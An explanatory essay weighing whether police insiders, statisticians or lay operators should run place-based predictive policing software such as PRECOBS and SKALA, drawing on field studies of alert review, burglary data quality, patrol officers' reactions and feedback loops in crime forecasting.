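# Who should operate predictive policing software: police insiders, statisticians or neither?

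## What the operator of predictive policing software does

Predictive policing uses past data and statistical or rule-based software to estimate where and when crime is likely, or who is likely to be involved, so that police can act beforehand. Place-based systems make estimates for areas, which range from a square a few hundred feet across to a whole neighbourhood. Person-based systems estimate which individuals are likely to commit crimes or become victims. Most systems in use are place-based, and police usually respond to their estimates only by adding patrols in the area for a few days, hoping that a visible police car will deter burglars.

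The operator of predictive policing software starts the analysis, checks the output, and passes it on or rejects it. For *Criminal Futures* (2021), Egbert and Leese studied this work in 11 German and Swiss police departments between 2016 and 2019, conducting 62 interviews and spending time beside analysts at their desks. Every department had set up its software to stop at some point and continue only when a human approved. One interviewee said that the technology was ready for full automation but the department had decided against it. Such decisions stemmed from distrust, much of it directed at the police's own data, which are often incomplete in the first days after a crime.

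The operator's job grew out of that of the crime analyst, a police employee who studies crime data to find patterns and advise on police work. Crime analysts may be sworn (officers with police powers) or civilian. Long before forecasting software, they plotted past offences on a map, divided it into squares and counted the offences in each; the squares with the most were the "hot spots". Some analysts picked out the clusters by eye, while others fitted a regression, a formula relating the number of burglaries in an area to factors such as earlier burglaries, vandalism complaints and empty homes. *Evaluation of the MPS Predictive Policing Trial* (Bryant, Azhar and colleagues, 2015), a study for London's Metropolitan Police, rated the simple methods as very useful but dependent on the analyst knowing the area.

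Manual analysis was also slow, and burglars had often moved on by the time a forecast was ready. PRECOBS (Pre Crime Observation System), a burglary forecasting program from the German company IfmPt, speeds up this analysis, and Egbert and Leese suggest that this may be its main contribution. A software developer told them that any capable police officer could do what PRECOBS does, but would get tired.

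The software is one step in a longer process. An officer at the scene of a burglary records how the thief got in and what is missing. Colleagues correct and complete the entry, sometimes days later. The software analyses it, the operator checks the result and writes it up, a planning unit finds the staff, and a patrol drives to the area. What the patrol does or prevents there changes the data the software analyses next. A mistake in the first report can affect every later step, and the operator is best placed to catch it.

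### A morning with PRECOBS

Egbert and Leese describe a Monday morning in the summer of 2016 at a police station in Switzerland. An officer sitting in a small office beside the control room loads the weekend's residential burglaries for the whole city onto a laptop and starts PRECOBS. A few clicks later he has a set of alerts. An alert is a software message that an area has a raised risk of crime for a limited period, here the next 72 hours. (Elsewhere in the book the usual life of an alert is five to seven days.)

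Before sending the alerts out, the operator checks the underlying data for each one to see whether the burglary looks like part of a series. He rejects one alert because the burglary seems to have come out of trouble in a relationship and so was probably a one-off. He confirms the others and writes a short memo for each, with a coloured map and some recommended measures. He forwards the memos to central planning and operations, which sends them on to local stations. Patrols then pay extra attention to those areas and may stop cars or check people.

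The officer's rejection was an override, an operator's decision to reject or change what the software recommends. It took no mathematics, but he had to know what kind of burglar the software is built to detect and recognise from a few recorded details that this burglar was of a different kind. Automation bias is the opposite tendency, to follow a machine's recommendation even against one's own evidence or judgement. An operator who confirms every alert may be showing automation bias, or may have received a batch of accurate alerts. Departments in the study reported accepting from about half to about 80 per cent of their alerts.

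### How a burglary becomes an alert

PRECOBS depends on near repeats, which are further offences close in place and time to an earlier one. The pattern is common in burglary. The usual explanation is that a burglar behaves like a forager. After a successful break-in, he knows something about the street, its homes and the risk of getting caught, so a second break-in nearby takes less effort than one in an unfamiliar district. He strikes several times and leaves before the police adjust. Bryant and colleagues cite a count of more than 100 burglaries in the San Fernando Valley in Los Angeles between 2001 and 2005 that took place within three hours and 200 metres of an earlier one. Without the total number of burglaries, this count shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

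Installing PRECOBS begins with a simulation on the department's past burglaries, which identifies areas where one burglary has tended to lead to others. The software then compares each new burglary in those areas with a list of criteria. It uses only the time, the method of entry, the haul, the type of housing, and the address with its coordinates. "Trigger" criteria, such as a quietly drilled window and stolen jewellery, point to a professional. "Anti-trigger" criteria, such as a smashed pane or a stolen television, point to an amateur. When a burglary meets the right combination of criteria, the software issues an alert for the surrounding area. The rules are fixed, and the program does not learn from its results.

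So the forecast is a classification of one past burglary, extended a few streets outward and a few days forward. If the classification is wrong, so is the alert. An analyst told Egbert and Leese about an alert for an apartment that had been vacant for four weeks, where the intruder may only have wanted somewhere to sleep. The data that PRECOBS used didn't include the vacancy. The interface helps the operator somewhat with such cases by marking missing values in yellow, triggers in blue and anti-triggers in magenta, but the colours can't show facts that nobody entered.

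### From alert to patrol

After accepting an alert, the operator prepares a map. By default, PRECOBS draws a 400-metre circle around the burglary. Neighbourhoods are seldom round, so the operator can redraw the boundary along main roads or railway tracks, which burglars on foot are assumed to treat as edges too. One operator recalled colleagues joking about a map that included a river and a sluice gate. The software can also overlay tiles of 250 by 250 metres, coloured from green to red by the number of past burglaries. Some departments switched the tiles off because patrol officers went to the red ones and neglected the rest.

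The finished memo usually fits on one page. It has the map, the period of the alert, the time and method of the original burglary and what the thief took. Many departments add advice, such as using plain-clothes patrols at certain hours, or a note that a dusk alert needs no extra staff on the morning shift. These details provide most of the material for an account, or a reasoned explanation of why a place is thought to be at risk and what police should do about it. Most departments then shorten the memo for patrol officers, who get a larger map, the dates and little else, with no indication of how confident the operator was.

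These tasks can be split between different people. North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, built its own software, SKALA (a German acronym for a system for crime analysis and anticipation). According to LKA NRW's *Evaluationsbericht SKALA Kurzfassung* (2018), the state criminal police office produced the forecasts in the pilot and sent each local force a web map every Monday, valid for seven days. The map marked 1.5 per cent of the small quarters in the force's district. The local force then used its officers' experience and current information about crime to choose which marked areas to act on, and reported its choice back.

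### Which systems are in use in late 2026

SKALA has outlasted most of its German rivals. Polizei NRW's *Further strengthening of data analysis to combat residential burglary in NRW* announced that all district forces in the state would receive SKALA's forecasts from the start of 2021. AI Justice Atlas' *Germany* (2026) lists it as fully operational in June 2026 and covering almost the whole state.

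PRECOBS has fared worse. Baden-Württemberg began a pilot in Karlsruhe and Stuttgart in 2015, and Gerstner's *Predictive Policing als Instrument zur Prävention von Wohnungseinbruchdiebstahl* (2023) evaluated it for the Max Planck Society. The state gave up the software in 2019 because of problems with data quality, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020), which still listed Bavaria as a user. PRECOBS needs data on past burglaries to predict new ones, and AI Justice Atlas adds that police later dropped it in major cities because the algorithm had too few data points to stay statistically reliable. The number of German states using hot-spot systems had fallen from six in 2018 to three by the time Statewatch's *New technology old injustice* (2025) brought together research from 2023 and 2024.

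The Swiss cantons of Zurich, Aargau and Basel-Land adopted PRECOBS, with the first use in 2013. Basel-Land stopped using it in 2020 because it no longer met the canton's requirements for crime analysis, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Precobs* (June 2023). That entry does not report that Zurich or Aargau stopped, but whether they still use the program in late 2026 is unclear. In 2022, Dutch police were using their own Crime Anticipation System, a risk map for allocating patrols.

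The British evidence is older. By late 2014 the Metropolitan Police was running three commercial products in two London boroughs each and had, at least in principle, assigned a model built by its own analysts to the other 26. In 2025 Statewatch counted the United Kingdom among the countries where earlier research had found place-based systems, but that does not show which forces use one now.

Stand-alone predictive policing software has largely disappeared in the United States. The best known was PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, which adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks to property crime. In 2020, Los Angeles stopped using it and Santa Cruz, the Californian city where the company began, banned predictive policing. By July 2026, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, SoundThinking had absorbed Geolitica's clients and was selling prediction as part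 of a wider set of police products. Bundling it this way probably makes it harder for outsiders to find out who, if anyone, checks each forecast.

The best-described operator routine is that of PRECOBS, a program in decline, which limits what one can infer from it. A PRECOBS operator can judge an alert by reading the report of a single burglary. According to AI Justice Atlas, SKALA uses hundreds of environmental factors, from the distance to a motorway exit to the social make-up of a neighbourhood. Such a forecast may not be based on any single burglary, so an operator who wants to challenge it needs other knowledge.

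### The dispute over the analyst's background

Long before predictive policing software existed, police departments argued about what analysts should know. Egbert and Leese, citing a 2013 textbook by the American criminologist Rachel Boba Santos, describe the question as whether a good analyst should first of all be familiar with the police profession or have a background in advanced statistics. While analysts did the analysis themselves, both sides had an obvious case, because the work required choosing a method, carrying it out correctly and judging whether the resulting pattern made sense on the street.

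Predictive policing software now does the calculations, which seems to weaken the case for having a statistician operate it. Egbert and Leese describe the analyst's new role as a mixture of supervisor, researcher and quality controller. One operator told them that generating an alert is not complicated, and that the hard part is deciding whether to distribute it. If the job is to press a button and compare the result with the underlying data, a layperson could in principle do it, and more cheaply, an option missing from the old dispute between police insiders and statisticians. Egbert and Leese mention this option but qualify it, because working out the story behind a burglary still takes some expertise and experience. The departments they visited had not agreed on who should operate the software, but most respondents wanted someone with at least some experience of crime analysis and a good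 command of spreadsheets and similar software.

The dispute often merges two distinctions, whether an analyst is a sworn officer or a civilian and which skills the analyst has. Domain knowledge is knowledge of offences, offenders, places, police records and police work. Statistical expertise is the ability to judge data, models, error and uncertainty, and to test whether a forecast or a measure works. Civilians can have a great deal of domain knowledge, for example from reading burglary reports for fifteen years, and an officer with a mathematics degree has statistical expertise. The officer at the Swiss station could reject his alert because he understood burglary, and a civilian with the same understanding could have rejected it too. A department that hires only sworn officers to get domain knowledge is using sworn status as a rough proxy for it.

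Judging a single alert mostly takes domain knowledge, but testing whether a year of alerts predicted burglary better than a simple map of past offences would have takes statistical expertise. The operator's routine checks don't include that test, so an operator could be excellent at them and never notice that the software had stopped being useful.

There are four views on who should operate the software. The first is that a police insider should, someone whose knowledge of crime and policing comes from working in the police, because spotting a bad alert takes experience of real offences and of how officers record them. The second is that a statistician should, because telling a good model from a lucky one requires measuring error. A third, cheaper option is a lay operator with data literacy, a basic ability to read, question and use data, and software good enough to make specialist knowledge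 unnecessary. The fourth view is that data scientists should do the modelling and a go-between should translate the forecasts for the police managers who have to use them.

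## The case for police insiders

An operator who has worked as a police officer may know things about a burglary that are missing from the report behind a PRECOBS alert. The operator has also written such reports and may know which entries to distrust. Patrol officers may pay more attention to a forecast from a colleague than to one from an outsider.

### Four burglaries with missing context

In *Criminal Futures*, operators give examples of alerts they would throw out. One alert followed a break-in at a vacant flat. The PRECOBS data showed only a break-in at a residential address, but the operator knew that nobody lived there. An intruder who wanted somewhere to sleep would have no reason to break into the occupied flat next door, so it made no sense to forecast further break-ins nearby.

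The same operator described a burglary in which the thief took only a PlayStation. PRECOBS had a record of the break-in and the stolen console. The operator thought the theft of a console alone suggested relationship trouble or a connection to drugs, and so a thief with no interest in the neighbours. The operator mentioned no other facts about the burglary, and seems to have reached a different conclusion from the software's using the same record.

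In another interview, an analyst described burglaries in which the only missing item was a television that someone had taken back after a break-up. The software had data on the break-in and the missing television, but only the analyst knew about the break-up. Whoever took the television wanted nothing else and had no reason to come back. But a stolen television is one of PRECOBS's anti-triggers, so a complete record might have prevented this alert without the analyst's help.

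A basement is technically part of the apartment, so the theft of bicycles from a basement can appear in the software as a residential burglary. The operator knew that the thief had only been in the basement and ruled out near repeats, because bicycle thieves are "not the professionals that we want to target". That is a reason not to send a patrol, but it doesn't show that the thieves won't be back. A thief who has found one basement full of bicycles might well try the next building. The forecast may have been right that another theft was likely, though not the kind of theft the department cared about.

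All four examples come from the operators' own accounts, and Egbert and Leese do not say whether more burglaries followed nearby. Most streets have no burglary in most weeks, so a quiet week after an operator rejects an alert is weak evidence that the operator was right, though the operator will probably feel vindicated.

Experienced operators also weigh the same fact differently. One would not send out an alert if a witness had described the burglar, reasoning that a burglar who knows he was seen will avoid the neighbourhood. Another accepted that a sighting lowers the risk, but said his department would still act on the alert if it knew of a series of burglaries in the area. Both positions are sensible, but neither operator offered figures. The PlayStation case has a similar weakness, because inferring drugs or a quarrel from a stolen console relies on a generalisation about who steals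 consoles. If that generalisation is wrong, the neighbours lose a patrol. An operator who favoured that explanation more often in poor districts would be applying a stereotype, perhaps without noticing.

Some of the missing context could go into the record. One department gave its operators a checklist with questions such as whether the burglar entered a living area or only a basement or garage, whether it could have been an inside job, and whether police might already have arrested someone. The officer at the scene could tick a box for basement burglaries, and the software could then screen them out. A box for vacant homes would deal with the empty flat. The break-up is harder to record because it may come out only when a detective talks to the couple, and a form can't cover everything that might matter. Somebody still has to look at the odd cases, but that person needs less police experience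 once the department has worked out which questions to ask.

Official guidance for operators gives a different example of a good reason to reject an alert: police have arrested the burglar, but nobody has entered the arrest in the database. This is the best sort of inside information because someone else can check it. An operator gets it by working in the building and talking to detectives, which a civilian can also do if the detectives will talk to civilians.

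### How burglary reports go wrong

The entries that do exist can be late or wrong, and here a former patrol officer has a more obvious advantage. Victims report most burglaries because they need a police report to claim on their insurance, so the burglary count is fairly accurate, but the recorded details are much less accurate.

Timing is a common problem in burglary data. A family back from a week's holiday can't say which night the burglar came, and some victims wait days before calling the police. One operator told Egbert and Leese that if a victim reports a burglary five days late, the software still treats it as new and issues an alert. By then most of the period of raised risk has passed. Detectives often narrow down the time later, but another analyst complained that nobody updates the file, so the time is still recorded as "weekend".

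Records of the method of entry are even less reliable. Officers choose the method from a list of numerical codes, and according to one analyst they know the code for levering by heart, so they often enter it even when the burglar did something else. Some officers who use tablets pick the first option in the drop-down menu. An officer who enters "levering" out of habit when the burglar drilled the window may leave out the one detail that would have triggered an alert.

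Even the type of offence can be uncertain. An analyst described a system with about 50 codes related to residential burglary. A patrol officer who can't remember the right one, 436000, may enter 400000, which means only grand larceny, and give an apartment as the location. The analyst then has to read the officer's free-text description to find out whether someone kicked the door in, which is burglary, or a brother smashed the piggy bank and took the money, which is larceny inside a dwelling. The classification can also change later. A senior officer said that, because officers work in shifts, a correction might arrive three days after the first report and change a burglary to property damage.

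Police departments make the problem worse by using their faster database. Most keep one system for administration, which opens a file as soon as someone contacts the police, and another for investigations, which is more reliable but slower to fill. Near-repeat forecasts have to be made before the investigation is finished, so the departments in the study fed their software from the administrative system. In one of them, analysts were working with unchecked entries half an hour after officers made them.

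A former patrol officer knows why reports are sometimes incomplete or late. One analyst remembered returning to the station at 3:30 a.m., half an hour before the shift ended, and entering only the most important details or leaving the report for the next day. An analyst with that experience will check reports from the end of a night shift more carefully. They may also be better at asking for corrections. Patrol officers don't benefit from correcting a file, and a senior officer said that explaining to them why analysts need good data was not easy. A request from someone who has worked nights may be better received, although nobody in the study tested this.

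However, much of this knowledge is easy to pass on. Egbert and Leese, who are academics, learned about the levering code, the drop-down menus and the file that reads "weekend" by asking people. A new civilian operator could learn the same things in a few weeks of reading reports beside an experienced colleague. The knowledge also goes out of date. An officer who left patrol when everyone wrote in notebooks has no experience of choosing the wrong item on a tablet.

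An insider who knows that officers enter "levering" too often has reason to distrust the entry, but still doesn't know how a particular burglar got in, or whether one entry in twenty is wrong or one in three. The analyst who described the habit said that he had to live with the uncertainty. To measure it, someone would have to compare a sample of reports with the evidence from the scene, which takes some statistical training but no patrol experience. A program could catch other mistakes without an operator, for example by comparing the date of the burglary with the date of the report and dropping alerts that are already out of date. Departments can also try to improve the reports themselves. Before one force of about 1,600 officers started using PRECOBS, it held an information event, sent out instructions on recording burglaries correctly and reminded officers to finish each report within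 24 hours.

### What patrol officers made of forecasts in Philadelphia

A forecast can't deter crime if patrol officers ignore it. In *Steps Towards Integrating Crime Analysis Into Local Law Enforcement*, Wernicke and Stallo (2000) told police managers that officers who become analysts win their colleagues' respect more quickly than civilians do. They added that civilians often have an education in analysis and are much more likely to make a career of it. They were giving practical advice and left open how much that respect matters.

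A later experiment in Philadelphia gives a fuller picture of how patrol officers react to forecasts. It ran from June 2015 to January 2016 and used HunchLab, a forecasting program from the company Azavea. For each eight-hour shift HunchLab selected three squares in every police district, each 500 feet across. Researchers assigned 20 districts at random to four groups of five:

- In the control group, patrols carried on as usual.
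- In the "awareness" group, officers heard about the squares at roll call and concentrated on them when they had time.
- In the "marked car" group, officers heard about the squares and the district also dedicated a marked police car to them.
- In the "unmarked car" group, the dedicated car was unmarked.

The first three months covered property crime during the day. The researchers then reassigned the districts at random and spent three months on violent crime in the evening. The experiment produced some positive results for marked cars against property crime and none for the other combinations.

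Eight researchers rode in the dedicated cars for just over 100 randomly chosen shifts to find out what officers thought of the squares. Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher analysed the resulting 101 sets of field notes in *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft*. They use "craft" to mean the knowledge, skill and judgement that officers pick up from daily experience, such as knowing who waits at which bus stop at what time of night.

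Many officers thought the forecasts ignored this craft, and some thought no computer could predict crime. One pointed out a man petting a watering can and asked how the researchers expected to predict the next burglary. Others wanted the researchers to ask street officers where the squares should go. Ratcliffe and colleagues did not test whether officers would have chosen better squares.

Two officers complained that the squares had not moved in the days after a homicide one block outside a square. They seem to have expected retaliation nearby, which does happen after shootings. HunchLab's model accounted for near repeats, but the officers could not see how it had treated this homicide. An operator who understood both the model and the officers' worry could have explained why the squares had not moved, or questioned whether they should have. This is probably the best argument for a police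 insider that the study offers.

The same two officers complained that roughly the same squares had come up three nights in a row without any violent crime. The researchers didn't check whether the squares had been the same. The officers' experience may also have misled them, because violent crime is so unlikely in a 500-foot square during one shift that three quiet nights are to be expected even with an excellent forecast. An insider who shared their intuition might have moved the squares for no good reason and won their approval for it.

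Much of the anger was about staffing and radio calls rather than the forecasts. Officers in the dedicated cars did not have to answer radio calls outside their squares, and the department had received no extra cars or staff for the experiment. These officers listened to calls about guns and fights while they drove around a quiet block, and felt that they were leaving the work and the danger to their colleagues. They were allowed to go when another officer asked for help, but many did not understand this at first. A well-respected operator might have cleared up this misunderstanding, but could not have provided more cars.

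Officers also accepted the department's ordinary crime maps, which used the same crime data as HunchLab. Ratcliffe and colleagues suggest that the maps may have been more welcome because they showed past crimes and let officers decide how to respond. If so, how a department presents a forecast and how much choice it leaves to patrols may matter more than whether the operator used to be a police officer.

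Some officers found the forecasts useful. One had worked in her district for quite a few years and liked the forecast squares because they occasionally took her down streets she had never patrolled. She was surprised at how many there were. Others said the repeated visits gave them time to talk to residents and gather information. The software added to these officers' craft, but the unfamiliar streets also show a gap in their knowledge. Officers know best the places where they already go, and an operator who relies on that knowledge may keep sending patrols back there. Ratcliffe and colleagues cite a Los Angeles police captain's account of officers who say they have worked somewhere for ten years and there is always crime there. That may be true, but a map of past crimes would show it too, along with crime in places the officers rarely visit.

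The study has limits as evidence about who should operate the software. Officers may have spoken differently because a researcher was present, and the researchers may have visited some districts more often than others. More importantly, the experiment didn't vary who ran the software. Officers resented forecasts that seemed to ignore their knowledge, but we can't tell from the study whether they would have accepted the same forecasts from a former sergeant.

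### The standing of civilian analysts

Interviews suggest that civilian analysts struggle to be taken seriously by police officers. For *Crime analysis and cognitive effects*, Sanders and Condon (2017) interviewed 42 crime analysts in eight Canadian police services. One civilian recalled a boss who asked whether she was a data entry clerk and whether she was worth her salary. Another analyst said officers arrived with a problem already defined and wanted the analyst to verify it, which made analysts into "query clerks". An operator in that position will find it hard to tell a superintendent that the latest alert is worthless, or that a favourite patrol area no longer needs patrols.

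Similarly, a guide from the POP Center, which promotes problem-oriented policing (studying recurring crime problems to remove their causes), reports that detectives and patrol leaders often keep their distance from analysts they don't directly supervise. This weakens the earlier reply that a civilian can find out about an unrecorded arrest or a break-up by talking to detectives, because in such a department a former detective would hear things that a civilian would not.

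Giving the job to a sworn officer doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Some of the analysts in the Canadian study were officers, and several said their superiors had dropped them into the job. One arrived after an injury, without much idea of what the work involved. Another had been in trouble and called the analyst's office the "penalty box", a place for troubled officers, the "walking wounded" and people close to retirement. Neither had much training in analysis. Colleagues didn't respect the work more because an officer was doing it, and the job may even have lowered the officer's standing. A department that wants a credible insider would have to find a good officer who wants the post, and avoid treating it as a punishment.

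Sanders and Condon also give reason to worry about how analysts earn approval. One analyst believed that patrol officers particularly valued a map showing where recently released offenders lived. Analysts also filled their weekly reports with information from street checks, which are officers' notes on people or activities they found suspicious. A map made from such notes partly shows where officers were already looking. Officers who follow it return to the same places and make more notes there. Another analyst kept track of "frequent flyers", people who offend repeatedly, partly because their release would push up the crime figures that her superintendent had to explain. Sanders and Condon conclude that crime analysis in these services mostly confirmed what police already believed and left their habits on the street unchanged.

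This evidence consists of analysts' descriptions of their own work, so it can't show how often the resulting maps were wrong. Officers' approval is a poor test of a map that repeats what they already think, though repeat offenders and familiar trouble spots may well deserve attention. An insider is more likely to share officers' assumptions, and so may produce analysis that is popular with them but mistaken.

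Civilian analysts also rely on experience. Brown and Ballucci (2024), in *Specialized knowledge*, found in interviews that analysts see themselves as having a special kind of knowledge, but do not always use rigorous methods and often rely on their familiarity with their district's offenders and crimes. For *The Effect of the Analyst-Officer Relationship on Crime Analysis*, Brown (2020) interviewed ten analysts and two officers in one Canadian province. The officers underused the analysts' work because they relied on their own experience, but the analysts relied on experience and discretion as well. Brown concluded that the two groups produce knowledge in much the same way. The sample is small, especially on the police side. If the finding holds more widely, though, civilian analysts already have much of what police insiders are supposed to bring, including the habit of trusting what they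 know about a district without testing it.

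## The case for statisticians

Familiarity with a district is useful, but someone still has to test the beliefs that come from it. Statisticians and quantitative social scientists train to do this, and the social scientists also learn to ask how the data were produced.

The argument for having a statistician operate the software starts from how much harm different mistakes do. An alert based on a misread burglary wastes a few days of extra patrols in one area. A fault in the model or its data can misdirect patrols across a whole city for years, even though each burglary report looks normal.

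### Why burglary falls where police send patrols

Unusually high or low figures tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It happens because an extreme figure is usually partly due to luck, and the same luck seldom recurs.

In a hypothetical city, 200 areas each average 2 burglaries a month, and any difference between them in a particular month is due to chance. In a typical month about 27 areas have no burglaries, most have one, two or three, and about ten have 5 or more. Those ten average 5.4, and police pick them for extra patrols. The next month their average should fall by 63 per cent, back to their real rate of 2, and this would happen even without the extra patrols.

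Real areas differ, which makes the drop smaller but doesn't remove it. Suppose half the areas average 1 burglary a month and the other half average 3. Police who pick every area with 5 or more burglaries in a month would get about 19 areas, nearly all from the worse half, so they have chosen sensibly. Even without police action, though, the average in those areas should fall by 48 per cent, from 5.7 to 3.0.

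Knowing the individual cases does little to prevent this mistake and may make it more convincing. An experienced officer can probably explain each drop, for example by pointing to an arrest in one area and a known burglar who moved away from another. Some of these explanations may be true, but all ten drops would have happened anyway, and nobody asks for an explanation of the areas that police didn't pick.

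The standard remedy is a comparison group. Before the patrols start, the department randomly chooses five of the ten areas to receive them. Regression to the mean affects both groups equally, so any effect of the patrols should appear as a difference between the groups. In the city of identical areas, each group would average 10 burglaries a month without patrols. If patrols prevent one burglary in five, the patrolled group would average 8. But chance alone often produces a gap of four or five between groups this small. To detect the effect reliably, the department would have to run the comparison for about three years or include many more areas. A statistician can work this out beforehand and stop the chief from declaring the patrols a success, or cancelling them, after one month.

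Few police analysts seem to make such checks. *A Need for Analysis* (Page, 2019) reports interviews with 20 police data analysts from 11 forces in northern England, most of them with years of experience. They usually found patterns by eye, and very few tested whether a change could have arisen by chance. Their senior officers wanted a page at most and a plain answer on whether something had worked. One analyst said senior officers "don't want to know what the p-value was". (A p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if nothing had changed except by chance.) The analysts had all taken a six-month course that included statistical programming, but a year later Page found that they weren't using the new techniques. So a department that hires a statistician may still get reports of only "up" or "down" if its managers ask for nothing else.

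### How patrols change the next forecast

A forecast can also help produce the data that seem to confirm it. Suppose software marks a street as high-risk for drug offences. The department sends a patrol, and the officers stop a few people, find drugs on one and record an offence. The software now has one more offence for that street and is more likely to mark it again. People may be selling just as many drugs two streets away, but no officer is there to see it. After a few months the records show a large gap between the two streets, and part of that gap exists only because of where the police went.

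Burglary is different because victims report it whether or not a patrol car passed that day, so streets without patrols still appear in the data. A drug sale rarely has a victim who wants to call the police. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats a comparison with the earthquake model that PredPol adapted. Seismographs are everywhere, so they detect an earthquake wherever it happens. Burglary victims provide roughly the same coverage, but for most drug offences the police have only their own officers, who can't be everywhere.

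*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) calculates how far the feedback loop could go. Its simplest model has one officer, two areas and an urn of balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, red for area A and black for area B. Every day someone draws a ball, puts it back and sends the officer to the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The model assumes that nobody reports crimes to the police, so an area adds no balls on days when the officer is elsewhere.

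If the two areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a level that depends on the starting balls and on luck, so it doesn't reveal that the rates are equal. If a visit to area A has a 10 per cent chance of turning up a crime and a visit to area B has an 11 per cent chance, the officer eventually spends practically every day in area B. Each visit to area B adds slightly more balls on average, which leads to more visits and so to more balls.

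This result describes the very long run. If the areas start with equal records, area B's records must grow about 86-fold before it gets even 60 per cent of the visits. Software that drops old crimes from its data, as PredPol did by training on a limited period, can concentrate visits in one area much sooner.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the model on drug data from Oakland, California, which Kristian Lum and William Isaac had compiled for an earlier simulation. One area had 609 recorded incidents and another had 7, a ratio of 87 to 1. Estimates of actual drug use based on public health data put the ratio at only about 1.6 to 1. Patrols allocated in proportion to drug use would have gone to the first area 61 per cent of the time. In simulations of 1,000 days that counted only the crimes officers discovered, the first area ended up with all the patrols.

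Reports from the public weaken the loop considerably. If discovered and reported crimes count equally, the formula in the paper gives area B, with its 11 per cent crime rate, about 54 per cent of the visits, which is close to its 52 per cent share of the crime. However, when Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol itself, the software still seemed vulnerable to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes.

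For most types of crime, the public supplies most of the records. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses make about 80 per cent of crime reports and police on the scene about 6 per cent. The German and Swiss departments that forecast only burglary are therefore much less exposed to any bias in police-generated records than a department that forecasts drug offences or counts them together with burglaries.

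Statisticians can correct for the extra crimes police discover in an area because they visit it more often. If police spend nine days out of ten in one area, the department discards nine out of ten of the crimes they discover there before updating the forecast. In the area they visit one day in ten, it discards only one in ten. In the simulations, this brought the estimates from both the urn model and PredPol to about the true rates. To use the correction, a department has to record where its patrols went and whether an officer discovered each crime or a member of the public reported it. The correction also assumes that officers discover crime at the true rate wherever they go. If they search people more readily in one neighbourhood than in another, it may not work.

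### Problems with victims' reports

Burglary data have their own distortions. Patrols may deter burglars on a street the software has marked. The street then has fewer burglaries, so the software stops marking it and the patrols leave. The forecast may have been right, but in the records it looks like a false alarm.

Victims are also more likely to report crimes in some places than in others. Moews (2025), in *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis*, warns that relations between police and residents affect the accuracy of crime statistics. In a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, the software predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims rarely reported crimes, regardless of how much crime there was. Police then decide which reports to accept. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware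 Models* gives the example of Kensington, where police were more likely to accept complaints from middle-class residents than from white working-class ones, and people in racially mixed communities were less willing to complain.

An operator who reads only the reports that come in will not see that others are missing. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's pattern of reports with those of similar areas. If an area's pattern is unusual, the department can look more closely there, though the difference doesn't prove that crimes went unreported or show how many.

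The direction of a distortion can be hard to guess. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore with a version of the PredPol model and two versions of an ordinary hot-spot map. They tested eight combinations of the number of officers, the types of crime and whether the public reported any crimes. The PredPol model detected the largest average share of crimes in seven of the eight. But its patrols became less evenly spread between neighbourhoods over time in all eight, compared with six for a map of the past month's crimes and three for a map that used a longer history.

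When the PredPol model used only aggravated assaults, patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods. When it used all recorded crimes, they shifted towards White neighbourhoods in most of the combinations, contrary to expectations from earlier work on Oakland. The simulation gives every crime the same chance of being reported, so it can't separate burglary from drug offences, and it assumes that patrols never deter anyone. Despite these important simplifications, it is a good argument for simulating a system with local data before buying it. It also suggests that a department can't escape feedback by going back to hand-made maps.

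A department can create the loop without forecasting software, as the Canadian analysts did when they built patrol reports from officers' street checks. One of them told Sanders and Condon that hot spots could now be identified with statistical confidence, and believed that the analysis had "taken the subjectivity out of it". A statistical test can show that officers' notes cluster in one place more than chance would explain, but not whether crime clusters there or only officers do. The analyst had the technique but, at least in this case, lacked the judgement about data that makes it useful.

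### How often analysts test police measures

*The Current and Potential Role of Crime Analysts in Evaluations* (Piza and Feng, 2017) has the largest set of figures on analysts' skills in this area. It reports an August 2015 survey of 167 members of the International Association of Crime Analysts, nearly all in the United States, about evaluation, which means testing whether a police measure worked. About 47 per cent had never been trained in evaluation, compared with 6 per cent for tactical analysis, the search for patterns in recent crimes that comes closest to an operator's daily work. About 42 per cent never did evaluations and another 41 per cent did them "not often". Only 11 per cent felt very confident about evaluation, compared with 46 per cent for tactical analysis.

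The gap doesn't seem to come from a lack of general education, since nearly 45 per cent of the respondents had a graduate degree. Piza and Feng also cite a survey in which about three-quarters of analysts had taken an undergraduate statistics class, although college courses didn't cover what analysts commonly needed. Borum (2020), in *Scientific and Technological Advances in Law Enforcement Intelligence Analysis*, writes that the association's certification exam includes research methods and advanced statistical concepts. But only 13 of the 167 respondents held the certificate.

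Sworn analysts were more likely than civilians to report at least some confidence in evaluation. This casts some doubt on the assumption that hiring civilians brings in statistical expertise, but the sample included only 17 sworn analysts, and confidence isn't the same as ability. Analysts whose agencies were working with outside researchers were also more confident. The figures are more than ten years old, the respondents volunteered and so may not be typical, and some of their departments may have had other staff who did evaluations. The later interviews in northern England produced similar findings, and in 2020 Police Professional's *‘Ethical oversight needed’ for police data analytics* reported that the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, had named insufficient skills and expertise as one of three main barriers to using algorithms in policing.

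Automation doesn't necessarily make the shortage less serious. For *The changing role of the law enforcement analyst*, Weston, Bennett-Moses and Sanders (2020) interviewed 61 analysts and supervisors in Canada, the United States and Australia, partly to find out which skills the work now requires. They found that weak data literacy made it hard to use new tools effectively, even when software automated parts of the analysis. This makes sense because software can calculate a risk score for an operator who doesn't know which crimes went into it or what the score means. Such an operator has no good basis for deciding whether to follow the score.

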